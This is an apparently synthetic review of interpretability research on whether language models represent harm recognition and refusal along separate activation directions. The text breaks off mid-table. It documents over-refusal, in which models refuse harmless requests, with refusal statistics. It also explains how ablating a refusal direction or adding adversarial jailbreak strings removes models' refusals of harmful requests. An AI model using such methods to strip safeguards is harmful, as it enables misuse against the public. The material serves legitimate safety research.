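# Whether language models recognise sensitive content and refuse it along separate directions

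## Recognising, refusing and what a direction is

Companies train chat assistants built on large language models to answer ordinary requests and refuse requests for help with something harmful. Refusing involves two things that are easy to confuse: recognising that the request concerns something harmful, and producing the refusal. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies what happens inside trained networks, look for traces of both in the numbers a model computes as it reads a request. They disagree about whether those traces are one thing, two things or many.

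*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives "how to kill the lights in my room?" as an example of a harmless question that sounds harmful. A model that refuses it may have mistaken it for a question about killing and refused for that reason. Or the model may have recognised a harmless question about lamps but refused anyway, because the word "kill" set off a refusal by some shorter route. There is room for disagreement because the user gets an apology and no answer in both cases.

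A model can also learn to recognise harmful requests before it learns to refuse them. Developers first train it to predict text from a very large collection of documents, and only afterwards train it to follow instructions and to refuse. According to *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026), a simple classifier can tell harmful from harmless requests using the internal activity of models that have had only the first kind of training. Refusal training therefore need not create recognition from scratch. It may connect refusal to something the model already computes, and that connection may be poor.

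### Four cases

Crossing the nature of the request with the model's response gives four cases.

| | The model refuses | The model answers |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | "How do I kill a person?", declined | A request for a fake news story, fulfilled |
| Harmless request | "How do I kill a Python process?", declined | "How do I kill a Python process?", answered |

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, sort their prompts into the same four groups. A well-trained model mostly refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones. Comparing only these two groups cannot separate recognition from refusal, because every harmful request in them is also refused. Any difference in the model's internal activity could reflect the harm, the refusal or both.

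Only harmful requests that the model answers and harmless requests that it refuses can show whether internal activity reflects recognising harm or refusing. If the activity on an answered harmful request resembles the activity on refused harmful requests, the response cannot explain the resemblance, because the responses differ. If it resembles the activity on answered harmless requests, the response is the better explanation. The same reasoning applies in reverse to the refused question about the lights.

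Behaviour alone does not show whether a model has recognised a request as harmful. People supply the labels "harmful" and "harmless", and a model that answers a harmful request may have failed to recognise the harm. Finding out requires examining the model's internals.

These informative cases are also scarce. Zhao and colleagues added a third collection of harmful requests, Sorry-Bench, because their models refused nearly everything in the first two. Models answer requests in some of Sorry-Bench's 44 categories much more often than in others, so the harmful requests a model answers probably differ in topic from the ones it refuses. Any comparison between the two groups therefore calls for some caution.

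### Over-refusal

Over-refusal is refusing a harmless request, usually one that resembles a harmful request on the surface. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) introduced a test set for over-refusal that Zhao and colleagues and Joad and colleagues both draw on. It has 250 safe questions of ten kinds, including questions that use words with two meanings ("Where can I buy a can of coke?") and questions about crimes in video games, and 200 unsafe questions for contrast. With its original system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation), Meta's Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the safe questions and partly refused another 21.6%. Without the system prompt, it fully refused 14% and partly refused 15.6%.

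Röttger and colleagues attribute this to "lexical overfitting", an excessive sensitivity to particular words. Some replies fit that explanation less well than others. For example, Llama 2 refused a question about killing someone in the game Call of Duty, saying it could not give such advice "whether in a video game or in real life". The model seems to have recognised the harmless setting but refused anyway, though the wording of a reply is weak evidence about the computation that produced it.

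Few of today's leading models wrongly refuse questions of this sort. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, ran six production models on the older over-refusal test sets and found those sets close to saturated. Anthropic's *Claude 4 1 System Card* gives a refusal rate of 0.08% on benign requests for Claude Opus 4.1, released in 2025, and in July 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 had among the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. Both Anthropic results come from the company's own tests. Refusal rates can be much higher on specialist subjects. In *RefusalBench* (2026), a benchmark of biology research prompts, Claude Opus 4.7 refused benign prompts in 91.7% of trials and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 41.7%. Each figure rests on only twelve prompts, run five times each, but the difference from the near-zero rates elsewhere is so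 large that it is hard to attribute to the small sample.

According to *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), when developers strengthen a model's safety training so that it rejects more harmful requests, it also rejects more harmless requests that resemble them. In *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), a model given stock refusals to imitate still declines to explain how to kill a Python process, an old example of this problem. A version given refusals with reasons also declines, adding that one should handle processes "in a safe and responsible manner".

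A refusal from a commercial service may not come from the model. Chat applications often run separate safety filters that intercept a prompt before it reaches the main model, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out, and Jordan had to log these blocks separately from the models' own refusals. Outsiders also cannot inspect the internal activity of these services, so researchers who want to study a model's internal activity use models with public parameters, often small ones. Zhao and colleagues used three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and warn that their findings may not apply to larger models.

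### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that runs to several thousand entries in models of this size, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write the work of one layer in two steps. If $x_i^{(l)}$ is the vector for token $i$ at the start of layer $l$, then

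$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}(x_{1:i}^{(l)}), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}).$$

The attention step (Attn) gathers information from token $i$ and the tokens before it. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) is a small network that works on that one token's vector. Each step adds its output to the vector, so the vector is a running total of the layers' contributions so far. This running total is called the residual stream. Researchers look for harm and refusal in its activations, which are its values at a particular token and layer. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into probabilities for the next token.

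Each token can attend only to itself and the tokens before it. In "how to kill the lights in my room?", the vector for "kill" can't contain information from "the lights", which comes later. Only vectors at the end of the question can draw on all of it, which is why most work on refusal reads activations near the end of the input.

The input continues past the end of the question because software wraps every message to a chat model in a chat template, which puts a marker before the user's text and one or more markers after it. Llama 2's template ends with a closing tag. The templates for Llama 3 and for Qwen 2, a model from Alibaba, close the user's turn and then add markers that open the assistant's. This gives two natural places to take a reading. The last instruction token is the final token of the user's text, here the question mark. The last prompt token is the final token of the whole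 input, at the end of the template's last marker, and the model computes the first word of its reply from there.

Zhao and colleagues argue that harmfulness shows up mainly at the last instruction token and refusal mainly at the last prompt token. The model has processed the entire question by both positions, and the closing markers add no information about it. If Zhao and colleagues are right, a study that reads only one position could miss either harmfulness or refusal.

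### Directions and the angle between them

One can treat each activation as a point in a space with several thousand dimensions. A direction is a vector $v$ in that space, scaled to length 1 because only where it points matters. The dot product $x \cdot v$ then measures how far an activation $x$ lies along $v$. Many researchers suppose that models represent concepts such as truth, sentiment or harm as directions, and that activations lie further along a direction when its concept is present. They usually find the direction by comparing activations on two contrasting groups of prompts.

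A recognition direction, in this sense, tracks whether the model registers content as sensitive, whatever the model then does about it. For harmful requests it is the harmfulness direction. A refusal direction tracks refusals, or produces them when a researcher adds it to the activations. The dispute is about how these are related, and the usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

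$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}.$$

It equals 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite ways.

Suppose $u$ is a refusal direction and $v$ a harmfulness direction, both of length 1. Moving an activation $x$ one unit along $u$ changes its position along $v$ by the cosine between the two directions, because $(x + u) \cdot v = x \cdot v + u \cdot v$. With a cosine of 0.9, moving the activation one unit towards refusal also moves it 0.9 units towards "harmful", compared with 0.1 units if the cosine is 0.1. This calculation applies at the layer where the researcher changes the activation. Later layers may well use the position along one direction to produce movement along the other, so a cosine near 0 doesn't show whether recognition causes refusal.

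### Harm and sensitivity

Much of this research concerns harmful requests, but developers also expect models to take care with personal information and contested political topics, which differ from harmful requests. A request for help with poisoning someone is harmful because of what it asks for, whereas most phone numbers that a model processes are harmless, such as those in a signature or on a company's contact page.

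In *Defeating Cerberus*, Zhang, Akkus and colleagues (2025) use the definition of personal information in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which is any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. They leave a more exact definition outside the scope of their work, but note that context affects what needs protecting and conclude that any safeguard against leaks should be flexible. The regulation's definition is broad enough to include a head of government's office address, which is public.

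XSTest includes questions that test this point. Some ask for private-sounding details about public figures or institutions, such as the address of the White House, and others ask about fictional characters, such as James Bond's social security number. GPT-4 fully refused 6.4% of the safe questions overall but 52% of those about fictional characters. Llama 2 declined to say where Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, had his office. Röttger and colleagues interpreted Llama 2's refusals of such questions as a sign that the model gave too much weight to what a question asked for and too little to whom it was about.

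"Recognition" of personal information can mean two things, which a study can easily confuse. A model may recognise that a text contains an email address, and it may also recognise that giving out that address in that setting calls for care. A direction found by comparing texts with and without personal details might track only the first kind of recognition.

### One direction, two, or more

The first answer is that recognising sensitive content and refusing it lie on one combined direction. It starts from Arditi and colleagues' finding that a single direction in each of 13 open chat models controls whether the model refuses. Their claim was about refusal, but Zhao and colleagues note that later work often assumed the same direction also encodes harmfulness. Zhang and colleagues deliberately treat recognising personal information and guarding it as one "composite concept". The second answer,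 which Zhao and colleagues defend, is that harmfulness and refusal each have their own direction. The third is that there are more than two directions, either because different kinds of refusal have their own, as Joad and colleagues argue, or because different kinds of harm do.

Whether recognition and refusal share a direction affects how to interpret a successful jailbreak, a prompt worded to get past a model's refusals. If a single direction carries both, whatever suppressed the refusal also suppressed the sign of harm, and a monitor reading that direction would miss it. If the directions are separate, the model may have recognised the harm and answered anyway. A developer could then detect the request by monitoring the harmfulness direction, even though the model complied. Zhao and colleagues propose a detector based on this idea.

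Whether the directions are separate also matters for over-refusal. A developer who wants the model to answer the question about the lights would like to weaken refusal without weakening recognition. If one direction carries both, weakening refusal weakens recognition by the same amount, and the model gets worse at recognising requests that really are harmful. If there are two directions far enough apart, the developer could in principle adjust refusal alone, though ordinary training changes many parameters at once and may also change other directions. If the model does recognise the question about the lights as harmful, adjusting refusal won't correct that mistake, and the developer would have to teach the model the difference between killing a light and killing a person.

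## How a direction is extracted and tested

Most researchers who look for a direction follow the same procedure. They choose a contrast set, two groups of prompts that differ in the property of interest, and run both groups through the model. They record the activations at one token and one layer, and compute a direction from the difference between the groups. Then they check that the direction also separates prompts they did not use to compute it. Finally, they change the activations along the direction to see whether the model behaves differently. Every step involves a choice, so two teams can compute rather different vectors and call both the refusal direction.

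### Choosing prompts and recording activations

Researchers usually look for a refusal direction by contrasting harmful requests with harmless ones. Arditi and colleagues took harmful instructions from four published collections and harmless ones from Alpaca, a general set of instructions for training assistants. They used 128 of each to compute candidate directions and another 32 of each to choose among them.

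Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, started from the same English data and added a filter. They gave each harmful prompt a refusal score based on the model's probabilities for the first token of its reply:

$$\text{refusal score} = \log \sum_{t \in R} p_t \;-\; \log \sum_{t \notin R} p_t.$$

Here $R$ is the set of tokens that typically open a refusal, such as "Sorry". A negative score means that these tokens have less than half of the probability. Wang and colleagues dropped harmful prompts with negative scores so that the remaining activations would relate to refusal. This filter makes sense for studying refusal alone, but it also removes the harmful requests that the model was inclined to answer, which are the ones that could show recognition without refusal.

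Some contrast sets consist of matched pairs instead. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, made two copies of multiple-choice questions, such as whether to take 10 dollars now or 100 dollars in a week, and appended a different answer letter to each copy. The two copies differ by a single token, so the direction can't reflect a difference in topic or length. Harmful requests are harder to match this closely, because making a request harmless often changes its subject too.

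A few hundred prompts are usually enough to extract a direction. Braun computed directions for 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B. For most behaviours, the direction from 150 prompt pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the direction from 500.

Researchers usually record the activation at or near the end of the input. The choice of layer varies more. Braun used layer 13 of 32, following earlier work. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, fixed a layer about 44% of the way through each model before running their experiments. Arditi and colleagues computed a candidate direction at every layer and every closing marker of the chat template, then selected one by its effect on refusal. The template and the wording around the content also affect the activations, which is a separate problem. Each prompt ends up as one vector $h$, which has 4,096 entries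 in Llama 2 7B.

### Three ways to compute the direction

The simplest estimator is the difference of means. If $\mu_+$ is the average activation of the prompts with the property and $\mu_-$ the average of those without it, then

$$v_{\text{mean}} = \frac{\mu_+ - \mu_-}{\lVert \mu_+ - \mu_- \rVert}.$$

With matched pairs, averaging the differences within each pair gives the same vector. This vector captures any average difference between the two groups' activations. If the harmful prompts are also shorter or more often phrased as commands, and the model's activations reflect that, the vector will partly reflect it too. The estimate also doesn't account for how widely the prompts scatter around their group averages, so the groups can overlap substantially along $v_{\text{mean}}$ even when a direction at an angle to it would separate them well.

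Zou, Phan and colleagues popularised a different estimator in *Representation Engineering* (2023), the work that gave its name to this way of studying models. They borrowed their procedure from brain imaging: design a task that brings out the concept, record the activity, and fit a linear model to it. For the last step they mostly used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. They took the differences within pairs, $d_i = h_i^+ - h_i^-$, reversed the sign of every other one, and kept the first principal component. Reversing a sign doesn't change a square, so if the signed differences average to about zero, this amounts to

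$$v_{\text{PC}} = \arg\max_{\lVert v \rVert = 1} \; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} (v \cdot d_i)^2 .$$

One can split the sum into the part that all the pairs share and the part that varies between them. With $\bar d$ for the average difference,

$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i} (v \cdot d_i)^2 = (v \cdot \bar d)^2 + \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i} \bigl(v \cdot (d_i - \bar d)\bigr)^2 .$$

If the members of each pair differ in the concept and little else, $\bar d$ dominates and the component is close to the difference of means. If they also differ in topic or style, that variation can dominate, and the component will then follow it instead of the concept. Consistent with this, Zou and colleagues got better results when the members of a pair were alike except for the target concept.

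The reversed signs matter because standard principal component analysis first subtracts the average of its inputs. Applied to the plain differences, this would remove $\bar d$, the part we want to find. *EasySteer* (2025), a software framework for steering, includes a variant that avoids this by subtracting each pair's midpoint from both members, which leaves $d_i/2$ and $-d_i/2$. The method also leaves the sign of $v$ undetermined, so EasySteer then compares the average positions of the two groups along $v$ and reverses the vector if the positive group's average is lower.

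A logistic probe is a classifier that predicts the label from the activation. It has a weight vector $w$ and an offset $b$, and estimates

$$P(y = 1 \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}} .$$

Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ to fit the predicted probabilities to the labels, usually with a penalty on large weights. The direction is $w / \lVert w \rVert$, which is perpendicular to the boundary where the classifier gives both labels equal probability. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) also uses this weight vector as a steering vector.

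A probe takes the scatter within each group into account. Suppose both groups form bell-shaped clouds with the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how widely and in which directions the prompts of a group scatter. The best weights are then proportional to

$$\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_+ - \mu_-).$$

Multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1}$ shrinks the axes along which prompts in the same group vary a lot and magnifies those along which they hardly vary. A probe can therefore give a large weight to a faint signal that happens to match the label very consistently. Also, with a few hundred prompts and several thousand dimensions, many boundaries will usually separate the training prompts perfectly. The penalty and the few prompts nearest the boundary then largely determine which one training produces.

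The estimators often give similar directions. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compares logistic directions with differences of means, layer by layer. For compassion, the average cosine similarity was 0.99 in a Llama model and 0.98 in a Qwen model. For honesty, it was 0.94 in Llama but 0.80 in Qwen, where the two groups overlapped more. So it is risky to assume the estimator makes no difference when comparing a probe from one study with a difference of means from another.

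### Checking the direction on new prompts

To test a direction, researchers compute $v \cdot h$ for held-out prompts and see how well this score separates those with the property from those without it. A common measure is the AUROC, the probability that a random prompt with the property scores higher than a random one without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect separation.

Zou and colleagues extracted a harmfulness direction from Vicuna-13B, an open chat model. They used 64 instructions from AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, and 64 benign ones from ShareGPT, a collection of users' conversations. The direction classified over 90% of held-out instructions correctly. They then added jailbreaks to the instructions. A handwritten jailbreak got past the model's refusals about half the time, and an optimised string of odd characters did so in the vast majority of cases.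 The direction's accuracy stayed above 90% with both. Zou and colleagues concluded that the model still had a consistent internal concept of harmfulness, and that it complied for some reason other than failing to recognise harm.

This is good evidence that the activations still separated the two kinds of instruction, but weaker evidence that they were separated by harm. Testing on held-out prompts guards against a direction that fits only the prompts used to compute it, but not against one that tracks some other difference running through the whole collection. If AdvBench requests have a recognisable style, a direction that tracks the style will sort new AdvBench requests just as well, with or without a jailbreak attached.

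### Steering and ablation

The causal tests change the activations while the model runs. Let $v$ have length 1. Steering adds a multiple of it, and ablation removes whatever component the activation has along it:

$$\text{steering: } h' = h + a\,v \qquad\qquad \text{ablation: } h' = h - (v \cdot h)\,v .$$

The dot product with $v$ gives an activation's position along $v$. Steering changes this position from $v \cdot h$ to $v \cdot h + a$. Ablation changes it to $v \cdot h - v \cdot h = 0$, whatever the prompt. Neither operation changes the part of $h$ perpendicular to $v$.

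Steering tests whether moving along the direction is enough to change behaviour, and ablation tests whether the behaviour depends on the direction. Arditi and colleagues steer at a single layer by adding the full difference between the group means, which moves the activations of a typical harmless prompt to about the average for harmful prompts. They ablate at every layer and every token, because each layer adds its output to the residual stream and a later layer could otherwise restore the removed component.

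A strong enough push in any direction will disrupt a model's behaviour, so a change in behaviour means little without a comparison. Researchers can compare the direction with a random one of the same length, or measure its side effects on unrelated text. Sadeghi and Becker measured how much each intervention changed a model's next-token probabilities on neutral sentences, and compared directions only at strengths that changed those probabilities equally. Wang and colleagues discarded candidate directions that changed the first-token probabilities by more than a set amount.

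Zou and colleagues distinguish four kinds of evidence: that a direction correlates with a concept, that adding or subtracting it changes behaviour, that removing it damages performance, and that restoring it afterwards repairs the damage. They compared several ways of estimating a direction on the first three kinds. The concept they used was utility, meaning how good or bad a described situation is for the person in it. The direction found by logistic regression classified situations most accurately, but adding or subtracting it hardly changed what the model wrote. The difference of means did best across the three tests.

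Sadeghi and Becker examined this gap between reading and steering more systematically. They defined a family of directions,

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1} (\mu_+ - \mu_-),$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. A very large $\lambda$ gives the difference of means, and a small one gives a direction adjusted for scatter, much as a probe is. They tested truthfulness and sentiment in three models at ten depths. In 59 of the 60 combinations, the best directions for steering lay closer to the difference of means than the best ones for reading. Refusal was not among their concepts, and they computed their directions by formula rather than by training probes, so the result may not carry over exactly. Still, it is a reason to prefer the difference of means when the aim is to change behaviour, and not to dismiss a concept as causally idle because a probe's weights failed to steer.

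### Reading without control

A direction that sorts prompts perfectly may still play no part in what the model does. The researcher fits the direction from outside, using labels the model never had, and the layers that come afterwards may make no use of it. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, put this in terms of sensitivity. If $J$ is the matrix that describes how small changes in an activation change the scores the model gives to possible next tokens, then

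$$\text{change in scores} \approx a\,J v .$$

When $Jv$ is close to zero, moving along $v$ barely changes the output, however well $v$ separates the two groups. Shafran and Geva found that in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, the output was sensitive mainly to a small set of directions, equivalent to a median of 23 to 47 dimensions, or about 1% of the residual stream. These directions vary with the prompt. The output was 90% more sensitive to difference-of-means directions than to random ones, but only 38% more sensitive to linear-probe directions than to random ones.

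Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, give an example of a property that can be read from a model but doesn't control its behaviour. They studied the realization effect, a finding from behavioural economics that people who have lost money tend to take more risk while the loss is only on paper, and less once they have settled it. They tested whether Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, represents the difference between open and settled outcomes, and whether it uses that difference when it chooses how much to bet.

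They wrote 756 matched pairs of prompts, each with one paper outcome and one settled outcome, and took the difference between the two groups' means at layer 18 as the direction. The settled version lay further along this direction in 91% of held-out pairs, in 26 of 28 new pairs written by a different model, and in 81% of pairs from the betting and investment prompts they later used to test behaviour.

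They then steered along this direction on 648 prompts that asked for a wager between 1 and 1,000 Swiss francs and a risk level from 1 to 5. If the model's choices depended on the direction, steering towards "settled" and towards "paper" should have had opposite effects. The median change was zero at every steering strength, for both wagers and risk levels. The average wager rose by 7 to 15 francs when they steered towards "settled", and by 12 francs when they steered towards "paper".

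The unsteered answers also suggest that the model wasn't using the distinction. Prompts further along the direction came with larger wagers overall, but that association nearly vanished once Walsh and Barkett controlled for the kind of scenario and the sums involved. Within matched pairs, the difference in position along the direction had almost no correlation with the difference in wagers (0.07) or in risk levels (0.001). A researcher who looked only at the raw association could have mistaken a difference between scenarios for an effect of the direction.

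The choice of estimator is unlikely to explain why steering had little or no effect on the model's bets, since Walsh and Barkett used the difference of means. But they steered one model, at one layer and only at the final token, and they did not compute confidence intervals for the changes. The direction might also track a loose contrast between open and closed matters, not just the status of a bet. In a separate check, the model had to label each scenario as "paper" or "settled". It chose "settled" for 14% of scenarios without steering, 20% when steered towards "settled" and 12% when steered the other way. These small shifts were in the expected direction, but the check had flaws, including duplicated instructions in some prompts. If the shifts are real, the direction has some influence on how the model describes a scenario but little or none on how it bets.

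Two other papers found the same gap in different settings. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), a probe could predict whether a model's answer would be correct, but none of seven ways of choosing a steering direction consistently changed how often the model succeeded on held-out questions, though the evaluations were small. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), which studied errors on medical questions, the probe's confidence about a case did not correlate with the effect of steering on that case.

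A failed steering test doesn't prove that the model ignores the property. According to *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), a model can represent a concept in a form that no single direction captures, so adding a difference of means fails. Shafran and Geva say that steering mostly raises the probability of tokens that were already fairly likely. A refusal direction could therefore appear to have no effect on prompts that the model was very unlikely to refuse anyway.

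### An example with two axes

Suppose that recognition and refusal are separate, and that only two axes of the activation space matter. The first coordinate measures how strongly the model registers a request as harmful, and the second measures how strongly it tends to refuse. Refused harmful prompts average (2, 3), and accepted harmless prompts average (0, 0).

A researcher who has only these two groups computes the difference of means and gets

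$$(2, 3) - (0, 0) = (2, 3), \qquad \lVert (2,3) \rVert = \sqrt{13} \approx 3.61 .$$

The vector has a cosine similarity of $2/\sqrt{13} \approx 0.55$ with the recognition axis and $3/\sqrt{13} \approx 0.83$ with the refusal axis, so it is a mixture of the two. The researcher can't see this, because only the person who made up the example knows the axes.

Causal tests on this vector don't show that it mixes two directions. Steering an accepted harmless prompt by 3.61 along the vector moves the prompt from (0, 0) to (2, 3), and the model refuses. Ablating the vector from a refused harmful prompt moves the prompt from (2, 3) to (0, 0), and the model no longer refuses. Both results would occur even if only the second coordinate affected the model's behaviour.

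Using a different estimator does not settle the matter either. Suppose prompts within each group have a variance of 1 along the recognition axis and 9 along the refusal axis, with no correlation between them. The formula for the best probe gives (2/1, 3/9), or about (2, 0.33), which has a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the recognition axis. If the variances are swapped, the result is almost exactly the refusal axis. The same two averages can therefore yield a vector close to either axis, depending on how the prompts vary within each group.

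Adding harmful prompts that the model accepts and harmless prompts that it refuses shows whether recognition and refusal have separate directions or share one. The table gives the average positions of all four groups if the directions are separate, and one possible arrangement if there is a single combined direction.

| Group | Separate axes | One combined direction |
|---|---|---|
| Refused harmful | (2, 3) | (2, 3) |
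| Accepted harmless | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Accepted harmful | (2, 0) | (0.4, 0.6) |
| Refused harmless | (0, 3) | (1.6, 2.4) |

The top two rows have the same values in both columns, so the usual contrast set alone can't distinguish one combined direction from two separate ones. The bottom two rows differ between the columns. If the axes are separate, subtracting accepted harmless prompts from accepted harmful ones gives (2, 0), the effect of harm when the response stays the same. Subtracting accepted harmless prompts from refused harmless ones gives (0, 3), the effect of refusal when the request stays harmless. These vectors have a cosine similarity of 0. With one combined direction, the same subtractions give (0.4, 0.6) and (1.6, 2.4), which point the same way and have a cosine similarity of 1.

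Real activations won't be this regular. The effect of harm may be larger when the model refuses than when it answers. With all four groups, a researcher can check this by computing the effect separately for refused and accepted prompts.

Zou and colleagues also steered Vicuna with their harmfulness direction, on 500 new instructions. With the optimised string attached, refusals of harmful instructions rose from 16% to 81%. With no jailbreak, the share of benign instructions that the model followed fell from 94% to 86%. They describe this as making the model more sensitive to harm, but it may only have become more willing to refuse. Without a jailbreak, Vicuna refused 99% of harmful instructions and followed most benign ones, so the contrast set behind the direction probably consisted almost entirely of refused harmful prompts and accepted harmless ones. A vector like (2, 3) would raise refusals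 of both kinds of instruction under either explanation.

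## The case for one direction

The argument for a single direction is short. Suppose that removing one direction stops a model from refusing harmful requests, and that adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones. The model's position along that direction would then be enough to account for whether it refuses. In its simplest form, the view is that a model refuses a prompt with activation $h$ when

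$$v \cdot h > t ,$$

where $v$ is the direction and $t$ is a threshold. Over-refusal happens when a harmless prompt lands above the threshold, and a jailbreak works by pushing a harmful prompt below it. Anyone who wants to add a second direction for harm has to point to something that this one number can't explain.

Arditi and colleagues provided the evidence for both halves of the argument. They studied 13 chat models from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3), with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters.

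### How they chose the direction

For each model, they compared the candidate directions from every layer and closing marker using the same log-odds measure of refusal that Wang and colleagues later used as a filter. The winner was the candidate whose ablation lowered this score most on harmful validation instructions, subject to three conditions:

- Adding the direction had to make the average score on harmless instructions positive.
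- Ablating it had to leave the model's next-token probabilities on harmless instructions almost unchanged.
- It had to come from the first 80% of the layers, because a direction close to the output might only encode the first word of a stock refusal.

All of these criteria concern what the model does. None of them measures how well a candidate sorts harmful instructions from harmless ones.

The best directions came from different token positions and layers across models. In nine of the 13 models, the best candidate was at the last prompt token, but in both Llama 3 models it was four tokens earlier, at the marker that closes the user's turn. The layer ranged from about a quarter of the way through the model in Llama 2 70B to more than three quarters in Qwen 72B.

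Arditi and colleagues also filtered their validation and test instructions, dropping harmful ones that the model tended to answer and harmless ones that it tended to refuse. This left only instructions on which harmfulness and refusal coincide.

### What ablating and adding it did

Llama 3 8B refused 95% of harmful test instructions normally, but only 1% with the direction ablated. This count relies on stock phrases such as "I cannot", so Llama Guard 2, a classifier for harmful content, also judged the replies. The share it judged safe fell from 97% to 15%. The two measures differ partly because a reply can be neither a refusal nor harmful. For example, when asked for proof that the Earth is flat, one ablated model replied that it was happy to help and then explained that the Earth is round.

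The ablation did more than block particular words. When asked to repeat a stock refusal, the ablated Llama 3 8B did so.

Adding the direction made models refuse harmless instructions. Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga, on the grounds that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". The strength of the effect varied between models. On harmless validation instructions, the average refusal score after steering was 7.7 in Llama 3 8B but only 0.13 in Llama 3 70B, barely enough to meet the condition for selection.

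The models mostly kept their general ability after the ablation. Llama 3 8B's score fell from 65.8% to 65.0% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and from 75.9% to 74.3% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Most other changes were also small, though Qwen 7B lost 6.3 points on GSM8K. But all 13 models lost between 1.0 and 5.9 points on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. For example, when asked why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships, the unmodified Llama 3 8B rejected the premise, while the ablated version suggested reasons for a cover-up. So either the direction does something besides refusal, or correcting a false premise depends on some of the same computation as refusal.

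Results from Llama 2 also complicate the claim that refusal needs this direction. With the direction ablated and no system prompt, Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 79.9% of the requests in HarmBench, another test collection. With its default system prompt, which tells it to avoid harmful content, the figure was 22.6%. For Llama 2 70B, the figures were 62.9% and 4.4%. Qwen models showed no comparable drop, even with Llama 2's system prompt. A reply that isn't harmful is not necessarily a refusal, but something in the Llama 2 models still seems to prevent harmful answers after the direction is removed. Arditi and colleagues left the cause open.

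### From refusal to a sense of harm

Arditi and colleagues used "refusal direction" only to describe what the vector does. They acknowledged that it might represent "harm" or "danger", or have no simple meaning at all. Many later researchers went further and treated it as the model's internal sense of harm. That reading is appealing because the contrast set consists of harmful and harmless instructions, and the refusals that steering produces mention danger.

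The best evidence for the harm reading is a comparison with base models, which have had no training to follow instructions or refuse. In four models, researchers compared the refusal direction from the chat version with the base version's activations. The cosine similarity was high for harmful instructions and low for harmless ones, much as in the chat version. They concluded that the representation exists before safety training, which then repurposes it for refusal.

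This shows that the direction contains something the model had before it learned to refuse, but a mixture of recognition and refusal would give the same result. In the earlier two-axis example, the extracted vector was the mixture (2, 3). A base model with only the recognition axis would place harmful prompts at (2, 0), which still has a cosine similarity of 0.55 with (2, 3).

Their experiment with adversarial strings fits poorly with the idea that the refusal direction represents harm. In Qwen 1.8B, they added an optimised string of odd characters that gets past refusals to harmful instructions. The activations' similarity to the refusal direction fell to about the level of harmless instructions, whereas a random string of the same length had little effect. But Zou and colleagues' harmfulness direction in Vicuna still sorted instructions correctly with such a string attached. This comparison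 is loose because the models and strings differed.

In the other observation, the ablated Llama 3 8B was asked which of five requests it should accept. It chose a detective story and a list of tourist attractions, and rejected an explicit story, instructions for a petrol bomb and a violent manifesto, just as the unmodified model did. Its reasons were incoherent, and one prompt is weak evidence. Still, the direction had been removed from every layer, so the model must have used something else to distinguish those requests.

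The main experiments measured only the models' replies. They show that refusal depends on the direction in these models, at least without a cautionary system prompt. They don't show whether the direction carries recognition, which would require finding that the models can no longer tell harmful requests from harmless ones after it is ablated.

### Transfer across languages

If a single direction mediates refusal, it should not depend on the language of the request. Wang and colleagues tested this by translating the English instructions into 13 other languages. They ablated the English direction in models from four families and measured how often each model complied with 572 harmful prompts per language. Compliance rose substantially in every language. They then extracted directions from German, Chinese and Thai prompts in three models. Ablating any of these raised compliance to around 90%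 or more in all the languages in which the models normally refuse.

Unlike in other languages, the models answered most harmful prompts in Yoruba even before any intervention. Ablating the English direction raised Gemma 2 9B's compliance in Yoruba from 57% to 87%. Adding the direction lowered it to 28%, compared with 0% in most other languages.

This is good evidence that the models use largely the same direction to refuse in many languages. It is weaker evidence of what the direction means, because the prompts were translations of one another. Translation also preserved any other difference between the harmful and harmless collections, such as their subject matter. Wang and colleagues describe their analysis as "downstream" of the point where the model identifies harm.

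Yoruba was also the only truly low-resource language in the set. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, using Qwen2.5 14B. The table gives the percentage of harmful prompts that the model answered in each language, without ablation and after ablating the direction extracted from each of the four languages.

| Direction ablated | English | Belarusian | Bashkir | Tajik |
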